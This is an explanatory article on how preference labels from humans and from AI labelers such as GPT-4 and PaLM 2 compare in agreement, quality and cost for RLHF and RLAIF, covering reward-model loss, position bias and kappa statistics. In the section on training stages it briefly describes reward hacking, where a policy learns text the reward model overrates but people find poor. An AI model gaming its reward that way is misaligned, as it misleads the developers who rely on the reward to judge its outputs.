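# AI and human preference annotators compared: agreement, quality and cost, 2022 to 2025

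## What was being compared, and how is a label's quality measured?

Preference annotation is a step in training chat models such as ChatGPT. An annotator reads a prompt with two candidate responses and records which response is better. Developers collect many thousands of these records, called preference labels, and use them to train a model to produce responses like the preferred ones. In the early published work, the annotators were people, either crowd workers from open task platforms or experts with professional knowledge of the subject. From 2022 on, researchers replaced these people with language models and reported that the models' labels were about as good and far cheaper. Training on human labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and training on model labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

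### From a preference pair to a trained model

Preference training usually starts from an SFT model, a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. More example answers would help, but they are expensive to write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

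Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. One prompt asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older and smaller model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The human annotator chose GPT-4's answer. The prompt with its two responses is a preference pair, and the recorded choice is the preference label.

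Such a label is relative. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey, that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Many interfaces also ask how much better the chosen response is. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which had no midpoint and so didn't allow ties. The developers then reduced these finer answers to a binary signal before training.

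The labels go into a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers often build one by removing the last layer of a language model and attaching a small component that outputs a score. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, ties the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

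Training then minimizes the average, over all labeled pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model starts out giving both answers about the president the same score. The predicted chance of the human choice is then 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If GPT-4's answer scores 2 points higher, that chance rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13 and training pushes strongly to correct the scores. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it.

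In the last stage, the policy, which begins as a copy of the SFT model, writes responses to many prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective usually subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the SFT model. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to write text that the reward model scores highly but people find poor, which researchers call reward hacking. Some newer methods, most notably direct preference optimization, train the policy directly on the same preference labels, without a separate reward model.

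RLAIF changes one step in this sequence by having a language model, the AI labeler, read the two answers about the president and supply the label. The prompts, the responses, the reward model's loss and the training of the policy can all stay the same. Liu and colleagues describe this statistically as replacing the probability that a human would prefer A to B with an AI proxy. The open questions are how well the proxy matches human judgment and how its biases affect later training.

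### How a language model produces a label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), from Google and Google DeepMind, gives the most fully documented method for AI labelling. Its labels came from off-the-shelf models, meaning models that had not been fine-tuned for the rating task. The prompt opens with instructions. The short version for summaries describes the model as an expert rater and tells it to output 1 or 2 for the better summary. The long version resembles a handbook for human annotators and defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The instructions are followed by a few optional worked examples, the text with its two summaries, and finally the words "Preferred Summary=".

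The researchers calculate the preference from the probabilities the model assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token, rather than from a written verdict. They rescale the two probabilities to sum to one. If "1" has probability 0.60 and "2" has 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens, the preference is 0.80 to 0.20.

The researchers can add a reasoning step before this. They first end the prompt with a request to explain which summary is better. They then append the model's explanation to the original prompt, add the usual ending, and read the two probabilities.

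Language models also show position bias, a tendency to choose a response because of where it appears in the prompt. To counter it, Lee and colleagues run every pair once in each order and average the results. If response A gets 0.80 when it appears first and 0.40 when it appears second, its average is 0.60, so the final label favors A by 0.60 to 0.40.

That label carries more information than a choice alone, and the loss can use it. If g is the score gap r(A) − r(B), the loss for this pair is −0.6 log σ(g) − 0.4 log σ(−g), which is smallest when the reward model's probability for A, σ(g), is also 0.6. With a binary label for A, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened.

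A model judge is a language model that rates responses to evaluate other models, not to train them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three designs. The judge can compare two answers, with ties allowed, grade a single answer, or grade with a reference solution provided. Grading single answers scales better, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, but it can miss small differences between two good answers. Much of the evidence about AI labelers comes from model judges, because both do the same task of picking the better response.

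### Three claims that need different evidence

Advocates of AI labels usually make three claims together: that the labels match human labels, train equally good models, and cost less.

Matching is the easiest to test. People and the AI labeler label the same pairs, and the test counts how often their choices agree. Because two people often disagree about the same pair, this rate should be compared with how often people agree with each other. A rate of 75% would be poor on pairs where people nearly always agree and very good on pairs where they agree 70% of the time.

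To show that AI labels train models as good as those trained on human labels, researchers must train two policies that differ only in the source of the labels and compare their responses. The standard measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which evaluators prefer one policy's response to the other's. A win rate of 50% means that they favor neither. A result near 50% is weak evidence of equality if the sample is small, because with 100 independent comparisons the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. If the evaluator is a model similar to the AI labeler, a good score for the policy trained on AI labels may reflect little more than preferences the two models share.

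Two labelers with the same agreement rate can affect training differently. For example, each might disagree with the human choice on 20% of pairs, one at random and the other whenever the worse response is longer. Random errors partly cancel out over a large dataset, but the reward model can learn the second labeler's preference for length, and the policy will then exploit it. More generally, Liu and colleagues point out that optimization can concentrate on responses that the reward model greatly overrates, so accuracy on the original pairs does not guarantee a good policy.

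Comparing costs requires the price of a label from each source for the same task. The AI price includes the instructions, any reasoning, and the second run with the order swapped. The human price includes recruiting and training annotators, as well as the time they spend on each pair. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out annotator training, the difference between expert and crowd rates, and the work of setting up the AI labeler. Even a complete price per label would not give the cost of training an equally good model, because that also depends on how many labels of each kind the training needs.

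### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of a match is percent agreement (also called the agreement rate), the share of pairs on which two sources of labels choose the same response. Papers differ in what they compare. Lee and colleagues turn each AI preference into a plain choice, so 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B becomes A, and count how often it matches the one human label in the dataset. Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the chance that two judges of different types, each drawn at random, give the same verdict on a random question. Other studies use the majority label, the response that most of a pair's several annotators chose.

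An AI labeler's agreement rate depends on which human labels it is compared with. Suppose that every pair has one response that people tend to favor, and that the AI labeler and each human annotator independently pick it 80% of the time. The labeler then agrees with a single annotator on 68% of pairs and with the majority of three on 74%. The second figure is higher only because the majority vote filters out some individual lapses.

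Percent agreement also counts luck. Two raters who toss coins will agree on half of all pairs. Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* sets out the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each option. Two raters who agree on 80 of 100 pairs could therefore have a higher or lower kappa depending on those frequencies.

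| | Each rater picks A on 50 of 100 pairs | Each rater picks A on 80 of 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick A | 40 | 70 |
| Both pick B | 40 | 10 |
| They differ | 20 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 |
| Kappa | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 | 0.12 / 0.32 ≈ 0.38 |

Two raters who both favor A this heavily would often agree without reading anything, so the same 80% agreement gives a lower kappa. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a health-care study, eight raters filled in a checklist from medical records. On one item, agreement was 97% but kappa was only 0.027, because nearly all the answers were the same.

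The same preference labels can yield either kappa in the table. If A means "the response shown first" and the researchers shuffled the order, raters choose each option about half the time, and 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. If A means "the new model's response" and both raters favor the new model on 80% of pairs, the same choices give 0.38. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the study defined its options. With two options in shuffled order, kappa is roughly twice the agreement rate minus one.

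### What happens to ties

Some pairs have no clear winner, and studies treat them differently. Zheng and colleagues report their results under two rules. One keeps ties as a third verdict, so two judges choosing at random would agree 33% of the time. The other drops every comparison in which either judge declared a tie, which raises random agreement to 50%.

They also run the model judge in both orders and award a win only if the same answer comes out ahead each time. Inconsistent verdicts count as a tie. This rule is stricter than Lee and colleagues' averaging. In the earlier example, the labeler gave response A 0.80 in first place and 0.40 in second, so averaging favors A, while this method records a tie.

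How a study treats ties has a large effect on the agreement it reports. When GPT-4 compared pairs of first answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, dropping ties removed 484 of the 1,343 votes and raised its agreement with human experts by 19 percentage points. The increase came from excluding the hardest pairs, since GPT-4's verdicts stayed the same. Lee and colleagues get a similar effect by measuring agreement on summaries only where the human annotator was highly confident.

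Keeping ties can also cause a problem, because a judge may rarely declare one. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) used GPT-4.1 as a judge, with the responses in random order and a single run per pair, so inconsistent verdicts could not be counted as ties. The judge declared a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries. Such a judge will disagree with people on most of the pairs they rated equal, but the agreement score reflects this only if ties are kept.

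### How the claims arose, 2022 to 2025

In December 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model chose between responses using written principles. They trained their reward model on a mix of human and AI labels, and Lee and colleagues note that the work did not directly compare the two kinds of label.

The comparisons began in 2023 with related tasks. In March Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli compared ChatGPT with crowd workers at annotating text, and later that year Ding and colleagues examined GPT-3 as a data annotator. In May Dubois and colleagues released AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback. In June Zheng and colleagues published a study of model judges, along with about 3,000 expert votes. That study concerned evaluation, but it gave later authors a direct measure of how often a model and a person prefer the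 same chat response.

Lee and colleagues then compared RLHF and RLAIF on summaries and dialogue, and estimated costs using September 2023 prices. Their paper appeared at a machine learning conference in 2024. The conference version of UltraFeedback came out the same year, offering a large dataset of AI ratings that developers could turn into preference pairs without hiring anyone. By 2025 researchers were also using AI feedback in specialist fields. For example, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to supply the training signal for the correctness of medical answers.

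Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

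## How often do human annotators agree with each other?

Two people who judge the same preference pair typically choose the same response 60 to 80% of the time. The most familiar figures, 73% and 77%, come from one OpenAI paper on summarization, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). Later projects used different annotators, pairs and measures of agreement, so a single "human agreement rate" can be misleading.

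### Four collections of human labels

The annotators on the OpenAI project compared short summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers did many comparisons themselves before they wrote the instructions. They then recruited people through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling companies, and paid them by the hour. New annotators labeled a shared set of pairs, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only the people who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest of those.

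Annotators recorded their choices on a nine-point confidence scale. To calculate agreement, Stiennon and colleagues ignored the confidence and left out any pair on which either person was indifferent. On summaries from one baseline model, annotators agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The standard errors were 2 and 4 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. Across the whole training set, two annotators agreed 72% of the time.

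OpenAI used a similar procedure in 2022 for InstructGPT, a model trained to follow many kinds of instructions. It hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, part of which compared their rankings of responses with the researchers' rankings. These contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without the test, to see whether the model's responses would appeal to people who had not helped train it. Members of that group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

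Anthropic gave its annotators more freedom when it collected its helpfulness and harmlessness data, also in 2022. Crowd workers chatted with a model and, at each turn, chose between two replies, relying mostly on their own idea of what was helpful or harmful. Anthropic selected workers by spot-checking how well they wrote rather than by their labels, on the theory that people who held more interesting conversations would also be better judges. When it later compared the workers with its own researchers on about 320 pairs of replies, the two groups agreed on only about 63%.

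NVIDIA's annotators did a different task. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had them score each response separately for helpfulness and four other qualities on a five-point scale. The preference then follows from the difference between the two scores. Plain agreement would treat a one-point gap as no better than a four-point gap, so the researchers used a weighted kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between two annotators' scores) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

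Quadratic weighted kappa squares the gap between two annotators' ratings, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. For helpfulness, the kappa was 0.465 in the first round of collection and 0.791 in the released dataset. Neither number converts into a percentage of matching choices.

| | OpenAI summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 | Anthropic, 2022 | HelpSteer2, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
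| Annotators | Freelancers and staff of labeling companies | About 40 contractors | Crowd workers, mainly on Amazon Mechanical Turk | About 1,000 people in the US |
| Selection | Trial period, agreement with researchers | Screening test | Spot checks of their writing | Screening, then removal of people who often disagreed with others |
| Labels per pair | Usually one, with a shared pool for checks | Usually one | One | Three to five |
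| Ties | Left out of the agreement rate | Allowed in the interface | Not allowed, and weakest preferences left out | Possible, through equal scores |
| Annotator with researcher | 77% on one subset, 73% overall | | About 63% | |
| Annotator with annotator | 72% | 73% (screened), 77% (unscreened) | | Weighted kappa 0.465, later 0.791 |
| Researcher with researcher | 73% | | | |

### Why the figures differ

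Agreement depends heavily on how close the two responses are. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other on about 80% of the easiest pairs, which compared a sample from the SFT model with a summary written by a person. They agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs, which compared two varied samples from the same trained policy. The researchers and instructions were the same, so the choice of pairs alone changed agreement by about 15 points, as much as the full range of percentages in the table.

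Developers often need labels on these harder pairs. In the *Preference Data* chapter of his RLHF textbook, Lambert explains that preference training works best with responses from the model being trained or a close relative. He gives an example from his own use of ChatGPT in which the two responses had almost the same content. Leaving out ties and weak preferences removes many such pairs and raises agreement, as dropping ties did for GPT-4 in Zheng and colleagues' study.

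Selection probably explains part of Anthropic's lower figure. OpenAI kept annotators because they agreed with its researchers, which partly explains their high agreement with those researchers. Anthropic didn't select its workers this way. Its workers also judged open-ended conversations, which vary more than summaries, and Anthropic suspected that its 320 pairs were unusually difficult. A reward model trained on Anthropic's data was several points less accurate on those pairs than on the full test set.

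InstructGPT's unscreened annotators agreed with each other more often than its screened ones, which is a reason not to give selection too much credit for high agreement. The unscreened group produced no training data, however, so the two groups may have labeled pairs of different difficulty. In a separate test, OpenAI divided its annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups' labels at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Labels from some of these annotators therefore predicted the choices of the others fairly well.

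Annotators also agree more when the questions are clearer. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed on 61.65% of pairs when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed on 69.00% of pairs for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. With a single question, each person has to decide how much extra risk a more helpful answer is worth. The instructions for OpenAI's summaries had a milder version of this problem, because they listed the qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance but gave no fixed rule for trading one against another.

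NVIDIA and its supplier also clarified their guidelines during collection. For example, they settled whether coherence ratings should take earlier turns of the conversation into account, and how to judge helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. Kappa rose from 0.169 to 0.387 for coherence and from 0.465 to 0.706 for helpfulness. NVIDIA introduced new checks and filters over the same period, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the guidelines.

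Those filters raise agreement partly by removing disagreement. Three annotators rated each response, and two more joined when the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues then kept the ratings of the three who agreed most. The supplier removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and the researchers dropped pairs on which annotators still differed widely. The released dataset excludes about half of the annotations.

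If five people toss coins to choose between A and B, at least three always get the same answer, so keeping the three who agree most would produce 100% agreement even if nobody had read the responses. The effect was much weaker in HelpSteer2, because most responses needed only three annotators and the scale had five points. But its final kappa of 0.791 still measures agreement among the labels that were kept, rather than among all the labels collected.

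Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, reanalysed the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including the pairs that NVIDIA had dropped. They compared preferences instead of scores and found a weighted kappa of only 0.389. Annotators can give similar scores and still disagree about which response is better. If one gives the two responses 4 and 3 and another gives them 3 and 4, their scores for each response differ by only one point, but their preferences are opposite. The lower kappa is therefore more relevant to preference training.

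### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues studied whether disagreements were mistakes, using HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators favored different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. Annotators disputed 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

These shares look worse than the agreement rates above because a pair counts as disputed if even one of several annotators dissents. Suppose there are no ties and each annotator independently picks the generally favored response 88% of the time. Any two annotators would agree on about 79% of pairs, but a group of four would be unanimous on only about 60%.

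The researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. To test the scheme, three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs per dataset. They agreed moderately on the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
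| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Personal taste, often in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
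| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement. One MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed the considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Annotators could reasonably prefer either. In another case, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. The prompt doesn't make clear which the user wanted.

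Zhang and colleagues conclude from such cases that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not annotator error. Their evidence only partly supports this. They examined only disputed pairs, but many pairs that annotators agree on also differ in length or format. A careless click on the necklace question would look the same as a considered preference for short answers. The error category also includes cases where one annotator noticed a false statement and another missed it, and these made up a sizable minority in HelpSteer2.

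The researchers also used reward models to test whether annotators disagree purely at random. They trained the models to estimate how much people's opinions of a response vary, then used them to rank pairs of responses by how likely a strong disagreement was. For the best models, the probability of ranking a strongly disputed pair above one that was not strongly disputed was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Purely random disagreement could not be predicted from the responses, so these results show some pattern, though the models could detect only a little of it.

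### Separating carelessness from difference of opinion

An agreement rate cannot separate the two causes, because both lower it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, give a simple model that makes the problem precise. An annotator treats a share η of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. For a given pair, p is the chance that a careful annotator prefers response A. The chance of a label for A is then 1/2 + η(p − 1/2), and it follows that two annotators with the same η agree with probability

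1/2 + 2η²(p − 1/2)²

An agreement rate of 73% can arise in very different situations. Annotators may all be careful (η = 1) but split 84 to 16 on each pair. Alternatively, every pair may have an answer that all careful people would choose (p = 1), but annotators pay attention to only 68% of the pairs. Better supervision would remove all the disagreement in the second situation but none in the first.

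The usual way to check annotators is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. This works badly when opinion is almost evenly divided. If 55% of careful people prefer A, and the expert also has a 55% chance of preferring it, a careful annotator will agree with the expert 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for someone choosing at random. If both figures are 95%, the careful annotator will agree with the expert 90.5% of the time.

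Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many pairs an expert would have to check to identify careless annotators with reasonable reliability. For three of the four preference datasets they examined, the number was between 100 and 500 per annotator, even with the best possible statistical test. An annotator might produce 1,000 labels a week, so weekly checks could take so much of an expert's time that it might make as much sense to have experts do the labeling. The calculated numbers are rough because they rely on estimates of p, often from reward models.

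The researchers propose showing an annotator some pairs twice instead. A person with unusual but stable tastes will give the same answer both times, while someone who answers at random will do so only half the time. In the two situations that each produced 73% agreement, the careful annotators would repeat their choices on every pair, and the inattentive ones on about 84%. Even careful annotators will sometimes change their minds on close pairs, and the model has a parameter for this.

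Repeating questions helps identify annotators who answer at random, but not those who consistently use a shortcut, such as picking the longer response or the one that merely looks well sourced. Anthropic noticed that its crowd workers often chose responses with web addresses that did not work. Workers who made this mistake consistently would still agree with themselves and, if enough others made it too, with each other.

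*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes a way to check the labels of ordinary chatbot users, whom the developer cannot ask to label the same pair twice. Each user compares responses from two models of different strength. If people prefer the stronger model's response on 70% of prompts, an attentive user should choose it about 70% of the time and a careless one about 50%. A statistical procedure estimates each user's attentiveness from these choices, and the developer keeps the labels of the attentive users.

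This method again treats an unusual opinion as inattention. In their main analysis, Cai and Li assume the stronger model's true win rate is known and the same for all users. Someone who judges carefully but prefers the weaker model's style half the time would look just like a person clicking at random. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or accounting for the subject of their prompts where this assumption fails.

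Crowd workers can also have a language model do the work, and Veselovsky and colleagues reported in 2023 that many did so in a paid summarization task. Copying saves much more effort in writing than in choosing between two responses, so the study is weak evidence of how common the practice is in preference labeling. It could raise agreement where it occurs, because two workers who consult the same model tend to give the same answer. OpenAI and Anthropic collected the table's 2020 and 2022 labels before ChatGPT's release, so the practice cannot have affected those figures much.

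### How much of the disagreement comes from the task?

OpenAI's researchers disagreed with each other on about 27% of the pairs of summaries from the baseline model, even though they had written the instructions, knew what they wanted from a summary and were not paid by the pair. Hiring better annotators would probably not have removed this disagreement.

After the researchers discussed the comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the original disagreement must have come from details that one person had missed, or from unsettled questions about the standard. Discussion can also lead people to give way to a colleague, so the 95% does not prove that nearly every comparison had a right answer. Discussing comparisons would also be far too slow for tens of thousands of labels.

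Combining several annotators gives a smaller improvement. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority label of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Independent choices would produce a similar increase if each pair had one favored summary that every annotator and researcher picked 83% of the time. Two individuals would then agree on 72% of pairs, and the majority of three would agree with a researcher on 78%. Both lapses of attention and differences of taste could lead people to pick the other summary.

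The same researchers tried to improve their data by removing the labels that looked least reliable. Removing labels given with low confidence made the reward model less accurate, and excluding the annotators who agreed least often with the researchers brought no benefit. These changes should have helped if carelessness had been the main problem. However, the annotators had already passed a trial period, and an unscreened workforce might produce more bad labels to remove.

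Cheaper data collection does seem to lower agreement further. Averaged over its training data, OpenAI's trained annotators agreed with its researchers on about 73% of pairs, while Anthropic's lightly supervised crowd workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on about 63%. Some of that gap comes from the harder task and the difficult sample. Agreement among crowd workers was also low in a later study that used attention checks. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 workers from the platform Prolific scored 900 chatbot responses, and the agreement between one worker and the average of the others was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers suggested that workers may have lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time on each response.

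On this evidence, how developers recruit and supervise annotators accounts for perhaps ten percentage points of disagreement, and the task itself accounts for most of the rest. Annotators who know the task well and take it seriously still disagree on roughly a quarter of pairs, and on about a third of the hardest ones. Better questions could reduce some of this remaining disagreement, as the seven-point gain in agreement from asking about helpfulness separately suggests. But spending more on annotators won't make them agree when the prompt leaves the choice between a long answer and a short one to the reader's taste.

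## How often do AI labelers agree with human annotators?

A strong AI labeler chooses the same response as a person about as often as another person would. GPT-4 reached this level in two well-known comparisons from 2023 and fell well short of it in a third. Small models usually do much worse. Agreement has not risen steadily with newer models, although most of the evidence on them comes from tasks other than choosing between two responses.

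### GPT-4 and human annotators in 2023

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm* to simulate human feedback so that researchers could try out training methods before paying for real labels. To test the simulation, they counted how often their simulated annotators matched the majority label of three crowd workers, and how often a worker outside those three matched it.

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and took a qualification test of 25 questions. The researchers kept the 16 of 34 workers whose choices matched theirs more than 70% of the time, though the paper's discussion of limitations mentions only 13 workers. If the cutoff applied to those 25 questions, a worker needed at least 18 matches. Someone who would agree with the researchers on only 65% of pairs in the long run would still pass about three times in ten, so the test was better at removing poor annotators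 than at identifying good ones.

Dubois and colleagues built 13 simulated annotators from several language models, varying the prompt format, the worked examples, and the number of pairs submitted at once. This pool matched the workers' majority label on 65% of pairs, compared with 66% for the held-out worker. A few individual prompts did better than the pool, including a GPT-4 prompt that reached 68%.

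These rates are low for agreement with a majority label. If each worker independently picked the generally favored response 74% of the time, a held-out worker would match the majority of three on 66% of pairs, as in AlpacaFarm. Two individual workers would agree on only about 62%, close to the 63% that Anthropic found between its researchers and its crowd workers. On the same assumption, a labeler that always picked the favored response would match the majority on 83% of pairs, so GPT-4 could match it as often as a crowd worker does and still have plenty of room to improve.

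GPT-4 was also much more consistent than the workers. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one label differed from the majority of three other labels from the same source. The rate was about 35% for people and 10% for a single GPT-4 prompt. GPT-4 disagreed with the human majority on about a third of pairs, and because it rarely contradicted itself, its random errors can explain only a small part of that disagreement. To make the simulation more like human feedback, the researchers flipped a quarter of the pool's labels at random before training on them.

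Zheng and colleagues found higher agreement on MT-Bench. Their annotators were mostly graduate students, whom they treated as experts, and the responses came from six models ranging from the original LLaMA to GPT-4. For the first answer in each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with an expert on 66% of votes when ties were included, and two experts agreed with each other on 63%. Without ties, the figures were 85% and 81%.

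The 85% figure became the best-known evidence that GPT-4 agrees with people more often than people agree with each other. After dropping ties, the researchers had 859 comparisons between GPT-4 and an expert and 479 between two experts, so the difference between the two agreement rates has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The results fit equal agreement nearly as well as they fit a small advantage for GPT-4.

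Part of the gap between MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm probably comes from which pairs of responses were compared. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models of very different strength. In AlpacaFarm's training data, one small model wrote both responses in each pair. If its agreement test used similar pairs, many would have had no obvious winner.

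Agreement also depended on how GPT-4 gave its verdict. When it graded each answer separately and the researchers inferred its preference from the two grades, agreement with experts fell to 60% with ties included but stayed at 85% with ties excluded. Separate grades are often equal even when people prefer one answer.

Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) reported a less favorable result in *QLoRA*, a paper about fine-tuning large models with less memory. They had both GPT-4 and crowd workers compare several chatbots on 80 prompts, with ties allowed. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa that can handle more than two raters, was 0.42 among the crowd workers but only 0.25 between GPT-4 and the workers' majority label.

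To compare this with the other studies, we can estimate their kappas by assuming chance agreement is 50% with two options and 33% with three.

| | AI with people | People with each other | Kappa, AI with people | Kappa, people with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, simulated pool | 65% | 66% | about 0.30 | about 0.32 |
| Dubois and colleagues, best GPT-4 prompt | 68% | 66% | about 0.36 | about 0.32 |
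| Zheng and colleagues, ties kept | 66% | 63% | about 0.49 | about 0.45 |
| Zheng and colleagues, ties dropped | 85% | 81% | about 0.70 | about 0.62 |
| Dettmers and colleagues | | | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The *QLoRA* result is hard to attribute to noise in the human labels. Comparing GPT-4 with a majority label should have raised its agreement, and the human kappa of 0.42 is close to the estimate for MT-Bench's experts, so the workers weren't unusually inconsistent. But several of the chatbots were similar in strength, and the researchers noted that even people agreed less when they compared two strong systems.

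GPT-4 did somewhat better at ranking chatbots than at judging individual pairs. Its ranking correlated at 0.55 with the human ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. Errors on individual pairs can cancel out when researchers average over many prompts, so a model judge may rank chatbots usefully even if its individual labels often differ from human ones.

### How the prompt and the size of the model affect agreement

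Lee and colleagues tested many versions of a labeler based on PaLM 2, a family of Google models, using summaries and dialogue. For each task, they compared its labels with the one human label on each of 3,000 to 4,000 pairs from existing datasets. The best prompt reached 78.0% agreement on summaries, 69.1% on helpfulness and 72.1% on harmlessness.

Only the summarization task had a human baseline. Lee and colleagues compared their AI labeler's 78.0% agreement with human annotators to the 73 to 77% agreement among humans that Stiennon and colleagues had reported, but the 78.0% covers only pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident. For the two dialogue tasks, which used Anthropic's data, the nearest baseline is Anthropic's 63%. The AI labeler exceeded 63% on both tasks, but that baseline may have come from unusually hard pairs.

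Each task had a different best combination of instructions, reasoning step and worked examples.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Short, with two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Long instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Long, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
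| Long, with two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Long, with reasoning and two examples | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |
| Long, with eight examples | 69.8% | | |

Most of these differences are small. Careful prompting raised agreement by about two points over short instructions on summaries, and by less than three on the other tasks. With about 3,500 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points, although comparisons between prompts are more precise because every prompt was tested on the same pairs. The researchers picked the best prompts by their scores on these pairs, so the three headline figures are probably slightly too high.

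Worked examples raised agreement on harmlessness by up to 2.7 points but lowered it on the other two tasks. Eight examples cut agreement on summaries by more than seven points. To check whether they had chosen poor examples, Lee and colleagues ran the short summary prompt ten times, each with a different random example. The best run reached 76.1% agreement, the same as with no example. They suggest that the model could already do the task without examples and that adding them interfered.

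The researchers also tried self-consistency, in which the model writes several explanations with some randomness and the resulting preferences are averaged. This often helps with reasoning problems, but here it always reduced agreement. Averaging should remove random errors, so this is some evidence that the labeler's disagreements with people were mostly systematic. The randomly sampled explanations may also have been worse than the single most likely one.

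Model size affected agreement much more than the prompt did. On summaries, agreement was 62.7% for the smallest version of PaLM 2, 73.8% for the middle one and 78.0% for the largest. With the same instructions, the largest version was at or above the level of human agreement and the smallest was well below it.

Position bias may explain much of this difference. When the researchers swapped the two summaries, the smallest model chose the same position on 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for the largest. If the averaged labels on those pairs agreed with people only half the time, the smallest model would have matched people on about 79% of its remaining pairs and the largest on about 84%. The effect of position bias could be smaller than this suggests, because the pairs that a weak model judges consistently are probably easier than average.

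### Why text classification is weaker evidence

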